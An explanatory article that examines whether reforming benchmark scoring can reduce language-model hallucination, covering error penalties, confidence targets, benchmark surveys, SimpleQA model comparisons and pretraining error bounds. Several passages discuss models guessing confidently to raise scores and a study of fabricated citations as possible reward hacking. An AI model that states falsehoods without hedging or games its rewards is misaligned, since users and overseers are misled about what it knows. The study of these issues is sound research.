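# Whether reforming evaluation scoring alone can reduce language-model hallucination

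## Hallucination, abstention and how benchmarks are scored

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. They sometimes hallucinate, which means they present a plausible but false statement as true. When a model doesn't have the answer, it could instead abstain, or decline to answer, with a response such as "I don't know".

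Researchers disagree about why language models so often hallucinate when they could abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on the benchmarks on which developers compete. These give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same zero, so guessing can only help a model's score. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). If they are right, part of the remedy is easy, because it only requires changing how benchmarks are scored. Rival explanations include the statistics of training, the people and programs that rate answers, and the commercial appeal of a product that always gives an answer. If those matter more, changing the scoring alone may do little to reduce hallucination.

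In the preprint, Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

The model did not know the date, meaning that it could not reliably give the right answer when asked. Not knowing is no fault in itself, and it need not lead to error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the preprint for general readers, gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply say so when asked a question in Māori. DeepSeek-V3 instead stated a false date. It also did so without hedging, which is a separate failing, since a model can be wrong and still express uncertainty. A model that does not know a birthday can also guess it correctly, with a 1 in 365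 chance, and a grader would see nothing wrong with that answer.

Definitions of hallucination vary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring uncertainty, also counts unsupported and self-contradictory text as hallucination. It uses "confabulation" only for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that often change between attempts, as the three birthdays did.

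### How developers train and test a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus. The corpus contains many examples of fluent writing, but no labels marking which statements are true. Some facts appear in it thousands of times and others only once. The singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, is important in the statistical account of where errors come from.

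A pretrained model does little more than continue text. Post-training uses examples, ratings or rewards to turn it into an assistant. Developers may collect preferences between answers from people or other AI systems, train a reward model on those preferences, and use its scores to train the assistant. When a question has a checkable solution, they can use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, lists reducing hallucinations among the important goals of post-training.

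A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. SimpleQA, which recurs in this debate, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, and a second language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Most benchmarks use a cruder scheme called binary scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. The headline figure, accuracy, is then the percentage of questions the model got right.

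Developers use these figures to compare versions of a model while building it, to choose what to release, and to advertise the result. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document published with the model, gave results on well-known benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (programming tasks). Kalai and colleagues go further and write that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, down to the choice of data, architecture and algorithm. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know, but they describe this practice without measuring it.

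### What a wrong answer should cost

Suppose a marker deducts points for a wrong answer while an abstention still scores zero. This deduction is an error penalty; call its size k. A model that has probability p of being right gains one point with probability p and loses k points with probability 1 − p, so its average score for answering is

p − k(1 − p).

Abstaining scores zero. Answering therefore pays when p − k(1 − p) > 0, which rearranges to p(1 + k) > k, or

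p > k/(k + 1).

The quantity on the right is the confidence target, t. Answering scores better on average than abstaining when the probability of being right is above t. A benchmark designer can also choose t first and set the penalty to k = t/(1 − t). Under binary scoring, k and t are both zero, so answering scores better on average than abstaining if there is any chance of being right, even one in 365.

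| Confidence target t | Penalty k | Average score for answering if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The penalties climb steeply near the top, because at a 90 per cent target one mistake has to cancel nine correct answers. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75 per cent target. That is a slip; the formula gives 3, as does the Nature version.)

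A credit for abstaining can create the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and abstaining earns t points. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, −t/(1 − t) and 0, which are the scores under the penalty scheme, so the best decision on each question is the same under both. Kalai and colleagues used the abstention credit in their main experiment because they found it easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75 per cent of the mark, you should answer only when you are more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

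The choice between answering and abstaining was studied long before language models. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters and had to either name a smudged letter or reject it. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory, weighting the consequences of each decision and minimizing the expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) sets out the optimum rejection rule and shows how the error rate trades off against the rejection rate. The machine accepts the most probable reading if its probability clears a threshold, and otherwise rejects the character. The threshold depends on how heavily errors are weighted relative to rejections. The rule assumes that the machine has the right probabilities. If its estimates are off, it will reject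 characters it could have read and name ones it should have rejected.

Human examiners have long used a similar penalty, called negative marking. Kalai and colleagues list India's JEE, NEET and GATE examinations, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America and, in earlier years, the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. The penalty can be mild. On a question with four options, a blind guess has p = 1/4, so by the formula a deduction of one third of a point is enough to reduce the average gain from blind guessing to zero. The penalties in the upper rows of the table are little higher than that, but under a target of 75 per cent a model should withhold an answer that has a 70 per cent chance of being right, which few examiners would want from a student.

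Researchers who penalized errors in past evaluations usually did not tell the model about the penalty. Kalai and his co-authors propose an open rubric, which states the penalty in the model's instructions. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and would list the marks for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". They argue on theoretical grounds that one model can then be best at every penalty level. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best when it is harsh and a bold model when it is lenient, so no model is best at every level unless it is always right.

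To do that, the model would answer when its chance of being right exceeds the stated target and abstain otherwise, which the preprint calls behavioral calibration. Ordinary calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. Such calibration does not rule out hallucination. As the Nature paper points out, a model that answered every question wrongly, with zero confidence in each answer, would have a perfect calibration score. Behavioral calibration concerns whether the model answers or abstains, and a tester can check it by raising the target and watching how right answers and errors change.

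The formula does not determine which penalty to choose, and the harm from an error varies. A made-up expansion of an acronym is a nuisance, but overstating a lift's capacity could kill someone. The lecture notes give the example of a wrong birthday, which can be harmless in conversation but harmful in a hospital that uses it to verify a patient's treatment. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but do not quantify the differences. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported a "net score" in 2026 that deducts one point per error, which sets the confidence target at 50 per cent. Kalai and colleagues accept that any such number is partly arbitrary, but argue that even a randomly chosen target supports objective marking so long as the model is told what it is.

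### What "reforming the scoring" can mean

People use "reforming evaluation scoring" to mean changes of quite different depths. The shallowest is to rescore answers a model has already given. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA. They first gave the models only the question, then also told them that wrong answers carried no penalty and to make their best guess. The last column below is calculated by dividing their figures.

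| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. If each error loses more than about a twelfth of a point, GPT-5-mini scores higher. With a full point deducted, the scores per hundred questions are about −5 for GPT-5-mini and −56 for o4-mini, and a program that declined every question would beat both with zero. Changing the penalty reverses the ranking but does not change how often either model hallucinates. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

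Changing the score that developers use to select models goes further. A company with several candidate versions of a model might pick the one with the best penalized score, and so release a more cautious model than if it had selected on accuracy. Users would then see fewer hallucinations, even though the penalty was never applied in training. Selection will not help much, however, if all the candidates guess freely.

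The deepest change is to the reward used in training, where a penalty for wrong answers alters the model itself and makes it more likely to abstain on questions it tends to get wrong. A developer could change this training method without any benchmark changing, so its effects don't support the claim that scoring reform *alone* reduces hallucination, unless rescoring or selection prompted the change. If a leaderboard starts to deduct points for wrong answers and developers respond by training against the same deduction, some of the resulting reduction can fairly be attributed to the leaderboard.

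It also matters which measure of error a reform is meant to reduce. Total errors are the easiest to reduce, because a model that answers fewer questions will get fewer wrong. In the table, GPT-5-mini gave wrong answers to 77 per cent of the questions when told to guess and to 21 per cent without that instruction, though its underlying knowledge was the same. If it had attempted the same smaller number of questions but chosen them at random, its total errors would still have fallen to about 29 per cent of the questions, so most of the improvement came from answering less often.

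The error rate among attempted answers is harder to reduce, because the model has to abstain selectively on the questions it would have got wrong. GPT-5-mini did this in part. Its error rate on attempted answers fell from 78 to 57 per cent in the more cautious setting, so most of the answers it gave were still wrong. It kept 16 correct answers per hundred questions, where random abstention would have left about 8. Compared with the setting in which it guessed, it avoided about 56 errors per hundred questions but withheld nearly 6 correct answers.

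Confident errors are a third quantity, which neither column of the table isolates. "I'm not sure, but possibly 15 June" is still a wrong answer if the birthday is another day, but it misleads less than the date alone. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined doesn't record this difference. The Nature paper describes this division as deliberately simple and suggests that later evaluations handle hedged language. Until they do, a developer could make confident errors rare by training a model to hedge every sentence, without reducing the number of wrong birthdays.

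## The case that scoring keeps hallucination alive

A guess at someone's birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but under binary scoring it still scores better on average than "I don't know". In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call Observation 1. It is the only formal result behind their argument about evaluation. The rest of their mathematics concerns errors that begin in pretraining, as does the entire seven-page supplement to the *Nature* version.

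### Why a guess always beats an abstention

Observation 1 concerns an exam question with a finite list of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives each response one point or zero, and always gives abstentions zero. The test-taker knows this but doesn't know which answer earns the point. According to the observation, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about which answer is correct.

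The proof takes a few lines. Some answer on the list earns the point. So if we take the probability that each answer r is right, and add these up over all the answers, the total must be at least one:

Σ Pr(r earns the point) ≥ 1.

If there are n answers, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more. The average score for giving that answer equals its probability, which is above zero, while abstaining always scores zero. Kalai and his co-authors call the proof trivial.

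The argument does not depend on how the model works or what it was trained on. A model that can search the web still gains by guessing when its search turns up nothing useful. The argument also covers questions that may have no right answer. If the test-taker thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that some answer would earn the point, the possible answers' probabilities of earning it add up to at least 0.1 instead of 1, so the best guess still has an expected score above zero. Guessing loses its advantage only when the test-taker is certain that no answer can earn the point.

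However, Observation 1 gives only the direction of the incentive. Its size is the probability of guessing right, which varies greatly. A blind guess earns an average of a quarter of a point on a question with four options, less than 0.003 on an unknown birthday, and almost nothing on the title of an obscure doctoral thesis. If all 4,326 SimpleQA questions asked for birthdays that a model didn't know, guessing would add about 12 correct answers, or 0.3 percentage points. For a model scoring around 20 per cent, the standard error on a test of that length is about 0.6 percentage points, so a developer could easily miss the gain.

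The incentive is much stronger when a model has partial information about the answers. In the SimpleQA runs described earlier, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions per hundred when told to guess, and got nearly 6 more right. Most of the extra guesses were wrong, but people notice a 6-point gain on a leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is similar, except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Suppose both models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and B's guesses at the other 40 are right one time in ten. B scores 64 and A scores 60, although B has made 36 false statements and A has made none. A company that compared them on accuracy would choose B. With a penalty of one point per error, A would keep its 60 and B would fall to 28. They tie at a penalty of one ninth of a point,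 which corresponds to a confidence target of 10 per cent, the same as B's chance of being right when it guesses.

This would help explain why hallucination has persisted despite the many published methods for reducing it. A team that adopts one of these methods may turn something like Model B into something like Model A, and see its scores fall on most of the tests that people look at even though the model has improved.

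### How many benchmarks use binary scoring

The argument matters only if influential benchmarks score this way. In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten of them. They started with two leaderboards that combine existing tests. They took five tests from HELM Capabilities, the flagship leaderboard of a large evaluation framework, and six from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for openly available models. Three tests appeared on both, leaving eight. The researchers then added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, two widely cited benchmarks with their own leaderboards.

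| Benchmark | Task | Included through | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Multiple-choice science questions | Both leaderboards | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across many subjects | Both leaderboards | None |
| IFEval | Writing that obeys exact instructions | Both leaderboards | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM Capabilities | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | HELM Capabilities | Partial |
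| BBH | 23 difficult tasks from a larger collection | Open LLM Leaderboard | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Open LLM Leaderboard | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Open LLM Leaderboard | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairs to real software | Added individually | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from dozens of fields | Added individually | None |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" classes nine of the ten benchmarks it reviews as binary, with no credit for abstaining. WildBench is the exception, but a grader following its rubric may still score "I don't know" below an answer that contains errors.

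Ignoring errors has the greatest effect on a hard test. When the preprint appeared, every reported score on Humanity's Last Exam was below 30 per cent. A model that answered every question and got 30 per cent right would score −40 out of 100 if each error subtracted a point.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the authors chose them for their prominence. HELM alone contains hundreds of evaluations, so "nine out of ten" is not a reliable estimate for benchmarks in general. The authors defend their selection by arguing that the field concentrates on relatively few benchmarks. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported results for six of the ten.

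Some tests reward a model for admitting that it can't tell. The Bias Benchmark for QA, which is part of HELM, includes a question that describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that there is no way to know. But this test belongs to HELM's separate safety leaderboard, which fits the paper's claim that credit for uncertainty exists mostly outside the main rankings.

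Not all nine binary benchmarks test hallucination, though. An IFEval task might be to write a summary of at least 300 words without commas, and "I don't know" is hardly a sensible reply to that. A model that guesses option C on a multiple-choice test hasn't made up a fact. The argument works only if the habit of guessing on such tests carries over to questions about birthdays and thesis titles. That may well happen, but a survey of scoring rules can't show it.

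Other researchers have found the same pattern. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four older benchmarks long used on leaderboards (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for abstaining. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) extends the point to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. When an agent lacks a necessary detail, it can ask for it or guess, and under most current scoring guessing does at least as well as asking.

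The grader for the database tasks in the AgentBench benchmark checks only whether the final table matches the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets the same score as one that looked it up. *Designing for Doubt* also cites Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. An error in these tasks can do far more damage than a wrong birthday, so giving it the same score as an abstention is harder to defend.

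### How a small penalty reverses a ranking

In OpenAI's post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues gave a real counterpart to Models A and B by comparing two of the company's 2025 models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. The figures come from the system card, the safety and performance report that OpenAI published with GPT-5. They differ somewhat from the results of the later runs described in the previous section. The bottom three rows apply penalties to the published percentages.

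| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

As in the later runs, o4-mini is more accurate but falls behind once the penalty for errors is large enough. Here a penalty of about one twenty-fifth of a point per error brings the two models level, and anything higher puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. Almost any penalty therefore produces the same ranking, so this comparison doesn't depend on choosing an exact value, which might seem to be the hard part of the reform.

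The negative scores in the last row may understate how well a model could do if it knew the penalty beforehand. A penalty of 3 corresponds to a confidence target of 75 per cent, but gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46 per cent of the questions it attempted. It had not been told to answer only when it was that confident. If it had known the penalty and been able to judge its own chances, it could have declined the doubtful questions and finished at or above zero. Its score of −56 therefore measures its default behaviour under a strict standard applied afterwards.

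The comparison also doesn't isolate the willingness to guess. OpenAI trained these models at different times, and the table doesn't show how much factual knowledge each one had. The comparison shows convincingly that accuracy can hide a large difference in errors, but it doesn't show that o4-mini guessed so often *because* benchmarks had rewarded guessing.

### Why they want to change the main benchmarks

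Kalai and colleagues think that adding a good test of hallucination would do little if the existing benchmarks stayed the same. They explain why by comparing hallucination with another bad habit, beginning too many replies with the word "Certainly". One extra test can fix that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects the model's score on anything else. But a model that learns to say "I don't know" on the new test may lose points on all the binary benchmarks.

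Suppose a developer averages scores from ten benchmarks on which Models A and B perform as before. Nine use binary scoring, and the tenth deducts a point per error. Model A averages 60. Model B scores 64 on each of the nine binary tests and 28 on the tenth, for an average of 60.4. The guessing model still ranks higher, despite its low score on the test that penalizes errors.

But that result depends on the numbers. If two of the ten tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, B's average would fall to 56.8 and A would win. A would also win if a single test deducted three points, since B would score −44 on it and average 53.2. Developers also don't have to use a simple average. A company that cared about hallucination could refuse to release any model that failed the one good test, whatever its other scores. So the claim that additional tests can't suffice is an unproven judgement about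 how developers behave. The preprint offers some evidence for it, quoting the 2025 AI Index's finding that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

Kalai and his co-authors would therefore add error penalties to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench and state the penalty in each question's instructions. Besides the theoretical reason given earlier, they have a practical reason for stating it. The harm from an error varies so much that developers would struggle to agree on one hidden penalty, and those whose models did badly could complain that nobody had told them the rules. Binary scoring could remain as a special case, with instructions to make a best guess even when unsure.

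"Why Language Models Hallucinate" does not claim error penalties as a new idea, and it credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with having already stated them explicitly in prompts. Its main addition is the argument that the benchmarks people already care about should adopt these explicit penalties.

However, a penalty can also be useful when it is left out of the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial systems that look up documents before they answer. It deducts four points per error, equivalent to a confidence target of 80 per cent, but gives the systems only the bare question. This is meant to measure how often a product abstains as shipped, separately from how well it follows scoring instructions. People who use chatbots rarely say how much a mistake would matter to them. A model could abstain exactly when an open rubric calls for it and still guess freely when a user asks for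 a birthday.

The open rubric also depends on models' ability to adjust to the stated target. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that raising the target barely changed how often open models abstained. If that holds more widely, a benchmark with stated penalties would at first show that models lack this skill, and developers would have to train it before they could use the scores to guide anything else.

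### How strong the claim is

Kalai and colleagues state their conclusion most strongly in their preprint's abstract, where they write that the "epidemic" of penalizing uncertain responses "can only be addressed" by modifying the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards. Strictly, this means only that ending a scoring practice requires a change in scoring, which is hardly surprising, though it is easy to misread as saying that nothing else can reduce hallucination. In the body of the preprint, they acknowledge that several post-training methods have already reduced hallucinations and call further progress "an uphill battle" under current benchmarks, which is a more modest and more plausible claim.

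In OpenAI's post, dated a day after the preprint, Kalai and colleagues make an even milder claim. They write that hallucinations persist "partly because" evaluations set the wrong incentives, and they deny that evaluations cause hallucinations directly. Yet they also call the remedy straightforward and predict that models will keep learning to guess if the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses. That prediction assumes that scoreboards affect what models learn, but the post doesn't explain how.

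Santosh Vempala left the same gap in the argument when he presented the work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk. He first observed that current evaluations give errors and "I don't know" the same score, and by the end concluded that post-training itself penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as errors. The survey of benchmarks supports the claim about evaluations, but it contains no information about the rewards any company used in training.

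Kalai and colleagues changed the title from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* for the *Nature* version. The new title suits the evaluation argument better because Observation 1 establishes an incentive, at least for a test-taker who wants a high score. To explain why models hallucinate, the argument would also have to show that the incentive shaped them.

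### From the best strategy to actual behaviour

The proof assumes that the test-taker knows the marking is binary. Students usually know this when they sit an exam, and may bluff because of it, but a model that receives only a question has no information about how its answer will be marked. If scoring explains the model's guess, it must have influenced the model during development. The developer may have trained the model with a reward that gave errors and abstentions the same zero, or kept selecting whichever version had the highest accuracy. Without some such process, we can't infer what a model will do from the best strategy for passing a test.

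*The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes the reward a model receives in training from the selection of models for release. Benchmarks influence release decisions, so reforming their scoring would affect those decisions first. Observation 1 applies to both stages, because an outcome reward of one for a correct answer and zero for everything else is a binary grader.

Kalai and colleagues write in the preprint that language models are "always in 'test-taking' mode". They had no experiment to support this at the time, and Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". The SimpleQA runs in the previous section provide a partial check. The description fits o4-mini well, since it hardly ever declined to answer, with or without permission to guess. GPT-5-mini declined most of the bare questions but almost none once it had that permission, so it was not in test-taking mode by default.

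OpenAI built both models while the prominent benchmarks were overwhelmingly binary, and it released the more cautious one despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Binary benchmarks therefore didn't prevent a large reduction in errors, and they can't by themselves explain why one model guessed so much more than the other. Kalai and his co-authors could fairly reply that OpenAI gave up only a couple of points on one test, and that a company might balk at losing more on the benchmarks it advertises. In that case, developers could still choose to accept lower scores under binary scoring, and the strength of the argument would depend on how often they refuse.

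Other explanations also predict the same behaviour. A model might give a false birthday because pretraining left it with a habit of completing such sentences, or because raters preferred definite answers, and Observation 1 would still be true. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and an incentive to answer as contributors, but don't separate the two by experiment.

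Naboulsi used invented references to test whether models fabricate because they can't retrieve the right answer or because training rewards it. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available model versions, some straight from pretraining and others from later stages of training. Some questions called for real but obscure sources that a model was unlikely to have memorized, and others had no correct source. A model that fabricates only because it can't retrieve the reference should behave much the same on both sets, since it can't produce a correct reference for either. If reward is responsible, Naboulsi reasoned, models should behave differently on the two sets, because the honest answer is different in each, and post-training should raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate is strongest.

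Fabrication rose from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent with post-training, which counts against blaming pretraining alone. But Naboulsi had predicted, before collecting the data, an extra rise on the questions where fabrication was most tempting, and this didn't appear, even with three more versions. The result doesn't rule the effect out, because the test had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve versions, and 83 per cent with fifteen.

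In another part of the study, Naboulsi changed only the prompt. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the post-trained models and reduced it in the three original pretrained ones. This could mean that post-training had taught the models to produce whatever looks well supported, or just that they had learned to follow instructions and supplied citations on request. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself, is possible but unproven. To prove that a reward causes fabrication, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changes with it.

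## The case that errors begin in pretraining

A language model can state false birthdays before anyone trains it to be an assistant or tests it on a benchmark. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce a model that states falsehoods even if every sentence in its corpus were true. If they are right, hallucination begins in pretraining, though binary scoring may help it persist.

Kalai and his co-authors try to show that a good but imperfect language model will make errors, and roughly how many. They limit the claim to such models because others can avoid errors entirely. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus. Both are poor models of language, because they don't reproduce the range and frequency of what people write. A perfect model of the language would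 also avoid errors, but it would need an impractical amount of training text.

### From judging a statement to writing one

The proof connects writing statements with judging whether they are valid. It divides all the plausible statements on a subject into valid ones and errors, counting "I don't know" as valid. A pretrained model has some probability of writing each statement, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the errors.

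Kalai and colleagues define the Is-It-Valid problem, a quiz in which each item must be marked valid or invalid. Half of the items come from the training text, which by assumption contains only valid statements. The other half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. A language model can take this quiz without further training. It marks a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Its misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of items it gets wrong.

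Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors, so the threshold is 1 in 1,000. Each error makes up 1 in 2,000 of the quiz items. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it writes that error with a probability above 1 in 1,000, which is more than twice the rate at which the error appears in the quiz.

The model can also wrongly reject valid statements. Suppose the valid statements it rates below the threshold make up 30 per cent of the training text, and therefore 15 per cent of the quiz. If the model is calibrated, about 30 per cent of what it writes will also fall below the threshold. There are only ten valid statements in all, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so together they can account for no more than 1 per cent of its output. The remaining 29 per cent or so must be errors, nearly twice the 15 per cent of quiz items that it wrongly rejected.

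Adding the two kinds of mistake together gives the general bound:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors. For a birthday question it is 2/364, or about 0.5 per cent, because the right date and "I don't know" are valid and the other 364 dates are wrong. For true-or-false questions the ratio is so large that the bound is uninformative, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

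The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that clears the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Requiring δ to be small is much weaker than requiring calibration in the usual sense, because δ concerns only one threshold. A model that gave every statement the same probability, regardless of whether it was true, would have a δ of zero.

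Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual text, a loss that falls as that probability rises. If too little of the model's probability lies above the threshold, scaling up everything above the threshold reduces the loss, and if too much does, scaling it down helps. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore end training with the share of its probability above the threshold close to the share of actual text there. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 provide some indirect evidence for this. They show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, though they don't measure δ itself.

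### What facts seen once reveal about facts never seen

The bound is only useful if we know how often a model misjudges statements. English spelling has patterns that a model can learn, and pretrained models seldom misspell words. Birthdays have no such pattern, since you can't predict one person's birthday from a thousand other people's. For facts like these, we need to know how often the model will meet one that was missing from its training data.

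Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If you collect N examples at random, an example would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest exactly when it appears once in the collection. The share of the N examples that appear once, called the singleton rate, is therefore an estimate of the "missing mass", the probability that the next example will be one you have never seen.

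To turn this into an error rate, Kalai and colleagues use a neat trick in the supplement to the *Nature* version. Training can't depend on the answers to questions that never appeared in the data, so we can imagine someone drawing those answers at random after training has finished. Whatever verdicts the model gives, it will then get half of the quiz items about those questions wrong on average. The factor of two in the bound cancels this half, which leaves the whole missing mass. After allowing for chance variation in the sample, the result is

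err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20 per cent and 364 wrong birthdays per person, the two middle terms are 0.55 and 1.46 percentage points. The model must therefore err on about 18 per cent of questions, minus its miscalibration. The allowance for chance depends heavily on the amount of data, as the table shows for the same singleton rate.

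| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lower bound on errors, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 points | None |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

The theorem is number 2 in the preprint and number 3 in *Nature*, and the two statements agree. The proof in the supplement gives the allowance as 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the permitted chance of failure. When γ is 1 per cent, the numerator is 6 ln N + 6 ln 300, and rounding 6 ln 300 up from 34.2 to 35 gives the published formula.

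The supplement also shows that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. It describes a program that memorizes every answer in its training data and, on other questions, picks an answer at random, abstaining only at the rate found in the training text. This program is perfectly calibrated, and in the 100-million-example case its error rate would be at most about 20.1 per cent.

That program makes no mistakes on the singletons, because it has memorized them, and all its errors concern facts it never saw. In the theorem, singletons indicate how much is missing from the training data. Real networks may well forget facts they have seen only once, but that would be an additional source of error.

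Kalai and colleagues write that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The first figure, the singleton rate, is formally a share of training examples rather than of people. If a corpus mentions Einstein's birthday six times, another person's twice and two other people's once each, its singleton rate is two in ten, although two of the four people's birthdays appear only once. The error rate likewise gives more weight to questions that come up often.

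The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the questions put to the model follow the same distribution as those in training, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues admit that these assumptions are unrealistic, but expect real conditions to produce more errors. The theorem also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, which is more favourable to their conclusion. That is reasonable for birthdays, but a model that knows someone's field and university can narrow down the title of their thesis, so the singleton rate may overstate errors on partly predictable facts.

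The newer theorem allows the corpus to contain many examples of "I don't know", whereas the earlier one that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) covered neither questions nor abstentions. Adding abstentions to the corpus only teaches a calibrated model to abstain about as often as the text does, not to save its abstentions for the facts it lacks.

### Testing the theory on small models

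Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate, which they call the monofact rate. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements about films, giving an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent by changing how often statements were repeated. As the singleton rate increased, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

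The direction fits the theory, but the slope is half what the singleton rate alone would suggest. For the 2024 bound to hold at a singleton rate of 100 per cent, miscalibration must account for most of the 50-point gap. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. The "minus δ" in these theorems can therefore be a large correction, so a singleton rate is not a direct forecast of a model's error rate. The researchers used the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly.

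They then deliberately increased miscalibration while leaving the singleton rate unchanged. In some of the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6 per cent of the training statements halved hallucination. They also fine-tuned four small transformer models, T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large, on invented biographies. For T5-small, at a singleton rate of about 28 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40 per cent. The model's accuracy at recalling facts when prompted then stayed about the same, while that of a normally trained model kept improving slightly.

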